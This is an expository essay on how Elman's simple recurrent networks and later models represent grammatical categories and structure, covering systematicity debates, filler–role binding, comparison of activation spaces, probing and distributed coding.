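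The network in Elman's diagram has 26 input units, 70 recurrent hidden units and 26 output units, with a layer of 10 units on either side of the hidden layer. It failed to learn the task when training began with the full language, so Elman trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero to 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent.

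On new sentences from the final mixture, the mean cosine between the network's output and the true next-word probabilities was 0.852, compared with 0.916 for the simpler language used in 1990. The standard deviation for the final mixture was 0.259, so performance varied considerably from word to word.

The individual predictions are more informative. In *boys who Mary chases feed cats*, the verb *chases* normally needs an object after it. Here *boys* is already that object, and the next word must be a plural verb to agree with *boys*, even though the singular *Mary* is closer. After *chases*, the network predicted a plural verb rather than a noun. It had kept the number of the first noun through a clause with a different subject, and had used the structure of that clause to rule out another object after *chases*.

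Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states to find where the network stored this information. The second component tracked the subject's number in *boys hear boys* and also across a relative clause. *Boy who boys chase chases boy* and its plural counterpart differed on this component through the identical words *who boys chase* until the main verb. The first and third components together separated the three types of verb, and also subjects from objects. The fourth separated nouns from verbs.

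Depth of embedding appeared in the first and eleventh components. A relative clause traced roughly the same path as the main clause but was displaced from it, and a clause inside that one was displaced again. The eleventh component accounts for little of the variation, so a clustering tree could easily miss a distinction that matters for grammar. The coding of depth also degraded after about three levels.

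An untrained recurrent network would also produce some of the repeated path that looks like reuse of one clause pattern. Elman's example sentences repeat the words *boy*, *chases* and *who*, and each word adds the same input term, U x_t, to the network's update every time it appears. Reading *chases boy* from two different starting states therefore gives similar paths with an offset between them. In a contracting network, that offset fades. The agreement predictions show that it lasted long enough to affect the predicted verb several words later, and training has to account for that.

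### Parts that are not physically there

Elman designed this experiment partly to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that standard neural networks could not explain why human thought is systematic. Thought is systematic in the sense that, for example, a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by constituent structure. Both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.

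A set of active concepts doesn't provide this. If *John*, *loves* and *Mary* are all active, the set is the same whether the thought is that John loves Mary or that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore required a further variable, "in construction vs not", to specify how the active concepts fit together. As Elman notes, they also argued that if a distributed network did turn out to have systematic constituents, it would merely implement the classical theory of symbols.

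The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied that a representation can have parts without physically containing them. The written sentence *John loves Mary* contains the word *John*, but a functionally compositional representation only needs a reliable process that produces it from its parts and another process that can recover them. Elman compared this to a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and the open state reflects the whole sequence without containing any of the numbers. He acknowledged that a real lock has only one correct combination, whereas his network had many grammatical states.

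Van Gelder's distinction answers the claim that a single list of activations can't have constituents. It doesn't show whether a particular network has learned a process general enough to handle new arrangements, which depends on the network's training data.

### Which words had appeared where?

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, turned this into a test. He pointed out that a sentence can be new even though every word in it has already appeared in the same grammatical position. He distinguished three degrees of systematicity:

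- **Weak:** the network handles new sentences after meeting every word in every position it will occupy.
- **Quasi:** it also handles new sentences with embedded clauses, but each word in an embedded clause must have appeared in the same position in a simple sentence.
- **Strong:** it handles words in positions where they never appeared in training, at any level of embedding.

Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say that the otter is chasing another one, without having heard *otter* as a subject.

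His treatment of a network by St. John and McClelland shows how the test works. Their language had 10 nouns, 10 verbs and 2,000 possible sentences. They held back 250 sentences from training, and the network assigned the right meaning to 97 per cent of these. But each noun fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so it could be missing from that position in training only if all 200 were among the 250 held back. With a random selection, this is practically impossible. The network had therefore shown only weak systematicity.

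The same arithmetic applies to Elman's relative-clause network. The first phase of training used 10,000 simple sentences containing 34,605 items. Each sentence had a subject, a verb and a full stop, so the remaining 4,605 items were objects. With only ten nouns and names, each would normally have appeared as an object hundreds of times before training introduced relative clauses. Elman's test sentences were new, but they almost certainly contained no word in a new position. Hadley concluded that Elman's work showed some systematic behaviour, though substantially less than people show. In 1994 he extended his analysis to six models, including Elman's, and found no clear demonstration of strong systematicity in any.

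Other researchers disputed the standard and the verdict. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that it was often unclear whether the models offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn met their challenge. Hadley later worked on a network that passed a version of his test. In *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Hebbian Connectionist Learning*, the network had to assign correct meanings to sentences with words in new positions. But its output layer already used explicitly combinatorial representations of meaning, so its success is weak evidence about networks that have to find such structure through prediction.

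### *Boy* as an object

Elman replied most directly in 1998, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He trained a simple recurrent network on a language with 1,030 possible sentences, some of them very rare. He found a sample of 1,000 sentences in which *boy* appeared as a subject but never as an object, although the grammar allows *boy*, like any other human noun, after *girl talks to*.

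After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network largely followed its data and predicted other human nouns much more strongly than *boy*. By 10,000 trials it had begun to predict *boy* as well. With much more training on the same sentences, this prediction faded. Elman interpreted these stages as rote learning, then generalisation, then recognition that the gap in the data was not an accident.

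His explanation fits the region theory. As a subject, *boy* shares contexts with *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob*, so its hidden states lie near theirs and it "inherits the same behavior". In a clustering tree from the 10,000-trial stage, *boy* appeared beside the other human nouns.

But the network makes this prediction from its state after *talks to*, before it reads *boy*, so the location of the states after *boy* can't affect it directly. The score for *boy* depends on that state and on the output row for *boy*, which training adjusts separately from the input connections. That row could resemble the rows for *girl* and *Sue* because all three words follow similar contexts elsewhere. A state after *talks to* that raises the scores of the other human nouns would then raise the score of *boy* too.

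This also explains why the output for *boy* after *talks to* later falls. Each time another word follows *talks to*, training lowers that output, and with enough repetitions this outweighs the effect of the resemblance. The region of hidden states matters for a different test, in which the network has to continue correctly after reading *girl talks to boy*.

A further experiment gives better evidence that learning about a category improves a network's predictions about the words in it. Elman trained 22 networks for the same length of time on samples of 20 to 5,000 sentences. Six words occurred equally often in several samples of different sizes, and the networks' predictions about all six were better with larger samples. Since the words' own frequency stayed the same, the improvement probably came from what the networks had learned about similar words. However, the larger samples could also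 have put the six words in more varied sentences, so some of the improvement could have come from experience with the words themselves.

### When a word has only one context

Recurrent networks later failed a test in which a new word shared almost no contexts with other words in its category. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network has to translate into actions, so that *jump twice* becomes two jump actions. On a random selection of new commands, recurrent networks scored above 99 per cent. But when training included *jump* only as a command by itself, while other verbs appeared in every combination, the best networks correctly translated about 1 per cent of the new commands with *jump*. They also did badly on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training.

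The difference between *jump* and *boy* fits the account of how categories form. *Boy* appeared with many of the same verbs as other human nouns, while *jump* shared only one context with *walk* and *run*, so little in training would have moved it into their region.

Researchers have since overcome these failures. In 2022 Arkil Patel and colleagues showed that ordinary sequence models could score nearly perfectly on the *jump* problem after simple changes to the training data, such as adding more verbs. That same year, Denny Zhou and colleagues prompted a large transformer to break each long command into simpler ones, and it solved over 99 per cent of them. The 2018 scores therefore reflect particular training conditions, not a fixed limit of neural networks. The second solution also shows that a model can succeed because of the procedure it follows, without any change in where its words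 lie in activation space.

### Fillers and roles

Research on recombination has since moved towards a geometry that doesn't need a category tree. In a tensor product representation, each word is a filler and each position in the structure is a role, and both have vectors. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector binds the two into a matrix. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

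For example, let *dog* be (2, 1) and *cat* be (2, −1), with (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role. *Dog* as subject gives (2, 1, 0, 0), and *cat* as object gives (0, 0, 2, −1). If we leave out the verb, *dog chase cat* is the sum (2, 1, 2, −1), while *cat chase dog* is (2, −1, 2, 1). Adding the two word vectors without roles would give (4, 0) for both sentences. Because the role vectors here are at right angles, multiplying the combined representation by one of them recovers the filler exactly, so this code is functionally compositional in van Gelder's sense.

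McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks arrive at such a code. In one experiment, a recurrent encoder read a list of up to six letters into a single hidden state, and a decoder wrote the list backwards from that state. The researchers fitted an approximation of the form

h ≈ M(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i and r_i are the vectors for a letter and its position, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and M and b stretch and shift the result. They then gave the decoder the approximation in place of the real state. With roles that counted a letter's position from both ends, the decoder still produced the correct list at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten networks. With the same role for every letter, which discards order, the approximation did very poorly.

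McCoy and colleagues also edited the states. When they subtracted the predicted vector for *C* in third place and added the one for *D*, the decoder wrote *D* instead, with nearly perfect accuracy. In the transformer GPT-OSS, they moved the adjective *clever* from the object to the subject in the model's internal vectors, and the model responded as if the sentence had been written that way. Across 31 kinds of edit to this model, the average success rate was 90 per cent. The structure therefore affects what the networks do, which a clustering tree cannot show.

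*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) extended the analysis to plain recurrent networks like Elman's and to two gated designs, the LSTM and the simpler GRU. When these networks copied or reversed lists of six numbers, substituting the approximation gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time on average.

Zhang and McCoy also withheld some combinations, such as the number 2 in first place, while fitting the approximation. On lists that contained a withheld combination, the approximation still worked every time for the plain networks and between 82 and 96 per cent of the time for the gated ones. This is good evidence that the states reuse a number's vector across positions. However, the networks themselves had trained on lists drawn at random, which would have contained every number in every place, so in Hadley's terms they had faced only a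 weak test.

Recurrence alone would also produce some of this structure. Without the squashing function and with a starting state of zero, a simple recurrent network that has read three words is in the state

h_3 = W²U x_1 + W U x_2 + U x_3

Each term depends only on a word and its distance from the end of the sequence, so the total is exactly a sum of filler–role terms, whatever the weights. A network with random connections would therefore have this structure too. Squashing distorts the pattern, but tests for it still need an untrained network as a control, just as tests for clusters do.

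The effect of the task is better evidence of learning. McCoy and colleagues found that roles counted from the end usually worked better for networks that reversed lists, and roles counted from the beginning for networks that copied them. Recurrence alone favours counting from the end, so it doesn't explain this difference.

Training on ordinary sentences may not produce such a strong effect. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) found clear filler–role structure in recurrent networks trained to reproduce sequences. But for four existing models of sentence meaning, an approximation that ignored word order did nearly as well as more structured ones, apparently because the models' training tasks depended little on word order.

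Filler–role structure is compatible with a category tree but doesn't require one. If two words share a role, the distance between their bound vectors is |f_1 − f_2| |r|, so a tree among the fillers would reappear within every role, at least before M stretches the space. But the letters and numbers in these experiments belong to no categories, and the code would work equally well if all the fillers were the same distance apart. Binding words to roles is closer to Wiles and Ollila's crossing regions than to a nested arrangement, because nouns from every category can be subjects.

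### Changing the arrangement itself

Editing a state moves the network to another point in activation space but doesn't change how the space is arranged. McCoy and colleagues' edits therefore show that the networks use filler–role structure, but not that a network without it would generalise worse. Changing the training data doesn't isolate the effect of the arrangement either. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from their invented taxonomy, their transformers stopped extending new properties to related entities, but the change also removed word statistics that could have supported those guesses directly.

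Elman's network would allow a simple test of inheritance. In a trained network, an experimenter could replace the arbitrary input connections for *zog* with the average of those for *woman*, *girl* and *boy*. If being in the right region is enough for inheritance, the network should predict *think* and *sleep* after a sentence-initial *zog*. The average for *bread* and *cookie* should not have this effect, nor should moving the connections the same distance in random directions.

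A positive result would show that being close to similar words helps, but flat clusters could also provide that closeness. To isolate the effect of nesting, one could train two sets of networks on the same sentences, with an extra penalty that controls the distance between the small animals and the large ones. Both sets would keep each group equally compact and predict the training sentences equally well, but only one would place the two groups in a common animal region. The training sentences would include a verb that all animals can take, but never with a particular large animal, such as *lion*, or the words most similar to it, *dragon* and *monster*. If the networks with the common region predicted that verb after *lion* more often, the broader category would be helping them with the new combination.

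## Is a region a distributed representation of a category?

At any moment, a recurrent network has only one hidden state, which is a point in activation space, not a region. This complicates the idea that a network might be said to represent the category *animal* if placing *lion* in a common animal region helped it predict what follows. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard account of how a single state can represent something. In a distributed representation, the whole pattern of activity represents the thing, and no unit is reserved for that thing alone.

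This definition fits *dog* easily, because each token of *dog* produces a pattern over the 150 hidden units of Elman's network. It doesn't fit *animal* in the same way, because the category corresponds to a set of patterns, one for each token of each animal word, and the network never holds the whole set at once. Calling the set a representation therefore needs further argument.

Hinton and colleagues proposed a way to represent a hierarchy of categories through shared parts of an activity pattern. They imagined dividing the units into two groups. All apes have the same activity in one group, which encodes the type, and different activity in the other, which encodes what distinguishes each ape from the rest. More general types use fewer units, so animal uses only some of the units that encode the ape type.

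Shared activity of this kind defines a region. If one unit has the value 1 and another has the value 0 for every ape, all apes lie in the slice of activation space where those two units have those values and the others can vary. Fixing more units gives a smaller slice inside it for chimpanzees. The category then has its own pattern, which is present whenever a member's pattern is. Hinton and colleagues noted that one subset of units could be common to apes and an overlapping subset to pets, so the scheme also allows regions that overlap without one containing the other. In a trained network, the shared part could be a component along a concept direction, a vector along which the states vary with category membership, instead of a separate group of units.

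### Why similar patterns have similar effects

Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training strengthens the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions.

The same thing happens in the output connections of Elman's network. When training corrects the score for a possible next word after the state h, it changes that word's row of V in proportion to h. That word's score after another state h′ therefore changes in proportion to the dot product h · h′.

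For example, suppose the patterns for chimpanzees, gorillas, gibbons and orangutans each have a dot product of 1 with themselves and 0.6 with each other. A correction that raises the score for liking onions by 1 for chimpanzees raises it by 0.6 for gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, and training continues until their scores are 0 and the chimpanzee score is 1, the gorilla score falls to 0.27. The score now depends less on what all apes share and more on what distinguishes chimpanzees.

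The network gets this result without a step that classifies gorillas as apes. How much of what it learns about one pattern carries over to another depends on their dot product, whether or not an analyst has drawn a region around them. A region's boundary affects this transfer only if the dot products drop across it.

### Regions in place of symbols

In his 1995 chapter, Elman proposed that a network's representations are regions of its state space rather than abstract symbols. He also proposed that the network's grammatical rules lie in its connection weights, which allow some movements between regions and make others difficult.

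Elman's best case for this view concerns types and tokens. A traditional symbolic system uses the same symbol for *John* wherever it occurs, so it has to attach an index to tell two occurrences apart, as in John₁ and John₂. A recurrent network gives each occurrence its own vector. The vector's position within the *John* region reflects the context, and that region lies inside larger ones for animate nouns and for nouns. One vector therefore marks the word, its category and its context, and Elman concluded that the network could distinguish types from tokens "without indexing or binding".

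This is an advantage of the architecture, but an untrained network has it too, because the word and its context both contribute to the state regardless of the weights. Training determines whether the differences between tokens contain useful information.

An index, unlike context, can also record whether the boy in one sentence is the same person as the boy in the next. Nothing in Elman's languages depended on this, so training did not push his networks to track it. Their states distinguish occurrences of a word but not the individuals it refers to.

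Elman thought the influence of context might explain shades of meaning. *Run* means something slightly different for a person and for a rabbit, and his later network's states after *burn* varied with the verb's subject. But he acknowledged that the simulations did not use these variants of the verb. A systematic difference between states does not by itself show that the network uses the difference.

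It is hard to find a part of the network that responds to a region as a whole. Each output unit divides the space in two with a flat boundary, and the side where its score is high extends far beyond any bounded region. After a human noun at the start of a sentence, the outputs for *think*, *sleep* and *eat* should all be fairly high. An analyst can describe the human region as the set of states where these outputs are all fairly high, but no single unit has to detect whether a state is in that region.

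Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argued that researchers should be explicit about which entity in a network carries content, and his account gives that role to clusters of states. A cluster is a reasonable choice for describing what the states have in common, but a shared component is better for explaining a particular prediction, because the output connections can respond to the component in a single state but not to the other states in the cluster.

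### Comparing positions in different networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland made a more general claim than Elman's. He proposed that a concept's content is its position in an activation space, so concepts with similar meanings lie near each other. One of his examples is a three-dimensional space of faces, though he thought a realistic one would have at least twenty dimensions.

In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. Two networks may have different numbers of hidden units, and even if the numbers match, the seventh unit of one has no particular relation to the seventh unit of the other. Deciding which dimensions mean the same thing would require the notion of sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to replace.

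Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match. Their method gives the same inputs to two networks, measures the distance between every pair of hidden states within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. If the three distances between *cat*, *dog* and *see* are 1, 11 and 12 in one network and 2, 22 and 24 in the other, the correlation is 1, however many units each network has. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change the result. Laakso and Cottrell preferred this to comparing clustering trees by eye, because they knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are.

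They tested the method on non-recurrent networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs came from measurements of each sample's light at different wavelengths, which they encoded in several ways:

- **Real:** each measurement was a number between 0 and 1.
- **Binary:** each measurement was a string of eight bits.
- **Gaussian:** each measurement was a bump of activity over five units.
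- **Sequential:** the input was only the sample's three-digit position in a list ordered by colour.

In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units. The correlation was above 0.87 between networks that used the same encoding, and above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings. Agreement between the real and Gaussian networks is unsurprising, because their input distances were already almost perfectly correlated. The binary encoding is a better test, because its input distances had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of the other two. Networks that used the sequential encoding agreed somewhat less with the rest.

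The second experiment varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten units, the average correlation between networks with the same encoding was 0.934, for both the real and the sequential encoding. The correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mostly to shorter training.

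The high correlations are good evidence that networks with different numbers of units can arrive at similar distances, but weaker evidence that they arrange the colours in the same way, because all the networks had learned the same five labels. Suppose two networks each put all samples of a colour at one point, and the distances between different colours varied by a fifth of their average, with no relation between the networks. The overall correlation would still be about 0.83, because about a fifth of all pairs would share a colour and have zero distance in both networks. A stricter comparison would leave out these pairs.

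In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) answered that this work compared the wrong kind of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as nose width. Matching neural states across two brains therefore doesn't show that the states have the same content. For example, two people could agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but only one might have beliefs about how animate they are. If that person thought rocks were livelier than turtles, it would be odd to say the two had similar concepts of a rock.

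They also doubted that a theory of meaning could be based on similarity. Being comatose is similar to being dead, but a comatose person is not dead. A theory that assigns "is dead" only a range of similar properties doesn't determine when "Nixon is dead" is true.

In their reply, Fodor and Lepore criticised fitting a smaller neural space inside a larger one, but this doesn't apply to Laakso and Cottrell's method, because correlating distances requires no such fit. Their distinction between neural and semantic dimensions is a stronger objection, and it applies to Elman's network. The network's input codes were arbitrary, so training would have gone exactly the same way if the code for *dog* had stood for *spanner*. The distances therefore reflect how a word is used in the training sequence rather than what it refers to. In Laakso and Cottrell's experiments too, the link to actual colours came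 from the samples, which the researchers used to match the points in one network with those in another.

Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate Churchland's theory and others, including Shea's account of clusters. Neuroscientists use a related method called representational similarity analysis, but Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues caution that it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For nested regions, correlated distances can show whether networks trained separately on the same text arrange its words in the same way, which is a narrower question than the one about meaning.

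### Visible, readable and used

The claim that a network has an animal region can mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that an analyst can see the region in the hidden states, that a probe can read membership in the category from those states, or that the network uses the distinction.

A pattern is visible if the distances between states fit the category tree better than they fit shuffled trees. Elman's clustering tree supports this kind of claim.

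A probe is a classifier that an analyst trains to read a property from the hidden states. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) distinguish information that is merely present from information that is explicit, for instance because a linear classifier can read it. An example from Hinton and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose a string consists of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *f*, and only *wig* and *leg* count as words. If the network has one unit for each letter, every string has a different pattern, so the information is present. But any weighted sum s of these units satisfies

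s(wig) + s(leg) = s(weg) + s(lig)

because both sides contain the same letters. No threshold can therefore put both words above it and both non-words below it. Extra units for the pairs *wi* and *le* solve the problem. For a category, the evidence needed is a linear probe that succeeds on held-out words and does better than one on an untrained network.

Even an accurate probe shows only what an analyst can read from a network's activity. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) argue that calling brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Experimenters can test this by changing the activity and observing the effect. The same standard suits artificial networks, where the gap between reading information and changing behaviour can be large. For example, Sakata and colleagues' maps often identified a concept's parent in models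 whose predictions were much harder to change.

Showing that a network uses a category, and not just the separate positions of its members, requires one change that has the same effect on every member. For example, a single vector that moves states from the animal region to the human region should make *think* more likely after *cat*, *dog* and *mouse*. The vector should come from other words, so that success doesn't depend on fitting it to these three.

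### Does a category tree favour distributed coding?

Local codes can form category trees too. A traditional semantic network has one unit for *canary*, another for *bird* and another for *animal*, with links between them. When activity spreads along the links, knowledge about one concept can affect similar ones. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that such a system is hard to separate cleanly from a distributed one, since many units are active in both. They presented distributed representations as a way to implement semantic networks, not as an alternative to them.

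The geometry of the states doesn't show whether a code is local or distributed either. Suppose *cat* is (1, 0) and *dog* is (0, 1), so each word has its own unit. Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves *cat* to (0.71, 0.71) and *dog* to (−0.71, 0.71), so each word now uses both units. The distance between the words is still 1.41. Rotation also preserves right angles and keeps flat boundaries flat, so every version of the nested-regions claim can hold for both local and distributed codes.

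Testing whether a representation is distributed requires examining the units themselves, and damaging them is a good way to do so. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 written words to randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units, and it became 99.9 per cent accurate. Removing one of these units usually made several words slightly less reliable rather than eliminating one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

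They also damaged the connections with random noise and retrained the network on only some of the words. The network also improved on the omitted words, even though the pairings were random, because all the words shared the same connections. One could similarly silence one hidden unit at a time in Elman's network and check whether predictions fail for one category or get slightly worse for many.

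A strict category tree loses much of the efficiency of distributed coding because it needs far more divisions than crossing features do to distinguish the same items. If each unit is either on or off, and is on for a particular set of items, four units can distinguish 16 kinds of item when the sets cross freely. They can distinguish only five when any two sets must be either nested or separate.

Units with continuous activity have a similar limit if the distances must fit a tree perfectly. Each split between two branches needs its own direction, so a tree over n words takes n − 1 dimensions, one fewer than a local code. Elman's 29 words would need 28 dimensions, and his network had 150. Gemma has far more vocabulary items than dimensions, so its word vectors can't form a perfect tree. Some distinctions must share directions, or the vectors must fit the tree loosely.

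Coarse coding shows how broad, overlapping sets can still identify an item precisely. Suppose each unit responds to any point within a distance r of its centre, and a point moves along a straight line. The pattern of active units changes whenever the point enters or leaves a unit's zone. With n units in a k-dimensional space, the number of positions the pattern can distinguish along the line is proportional to

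n r^(k−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit has become less specific.

Distributed coding also makes it easier to add a subdivision. In a local code, a new concept needs a spare unit with the right connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that if each of a million units connects to 10,000 others at random, the chance that even one of them connects to a particular set of six is one in a million. A distributed code can split one pattern gradually into two through small changes to many connections. Elman's network had this advantage only in its hidden layer. Its inputs were coded locally, so *zog* needed its own input code, though no new hidden unit.

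Graded membership is less distinctive of a distributed code, since a local unit can also be partly active. In a distributed code, however, a state can lie between two categories without a separate unit for the intermediate case, and similar states automatically have similar effects. Hinton and colleagues concluded that coarse coding is useful mainly when the right response to an item is close to the average of the right responses to its neighbours. A noun that behaves unlike the rest of its category therefore needs a component that sets it apart, and the output connections have to weight that component heavily enough to override the features the noun shares with the others.
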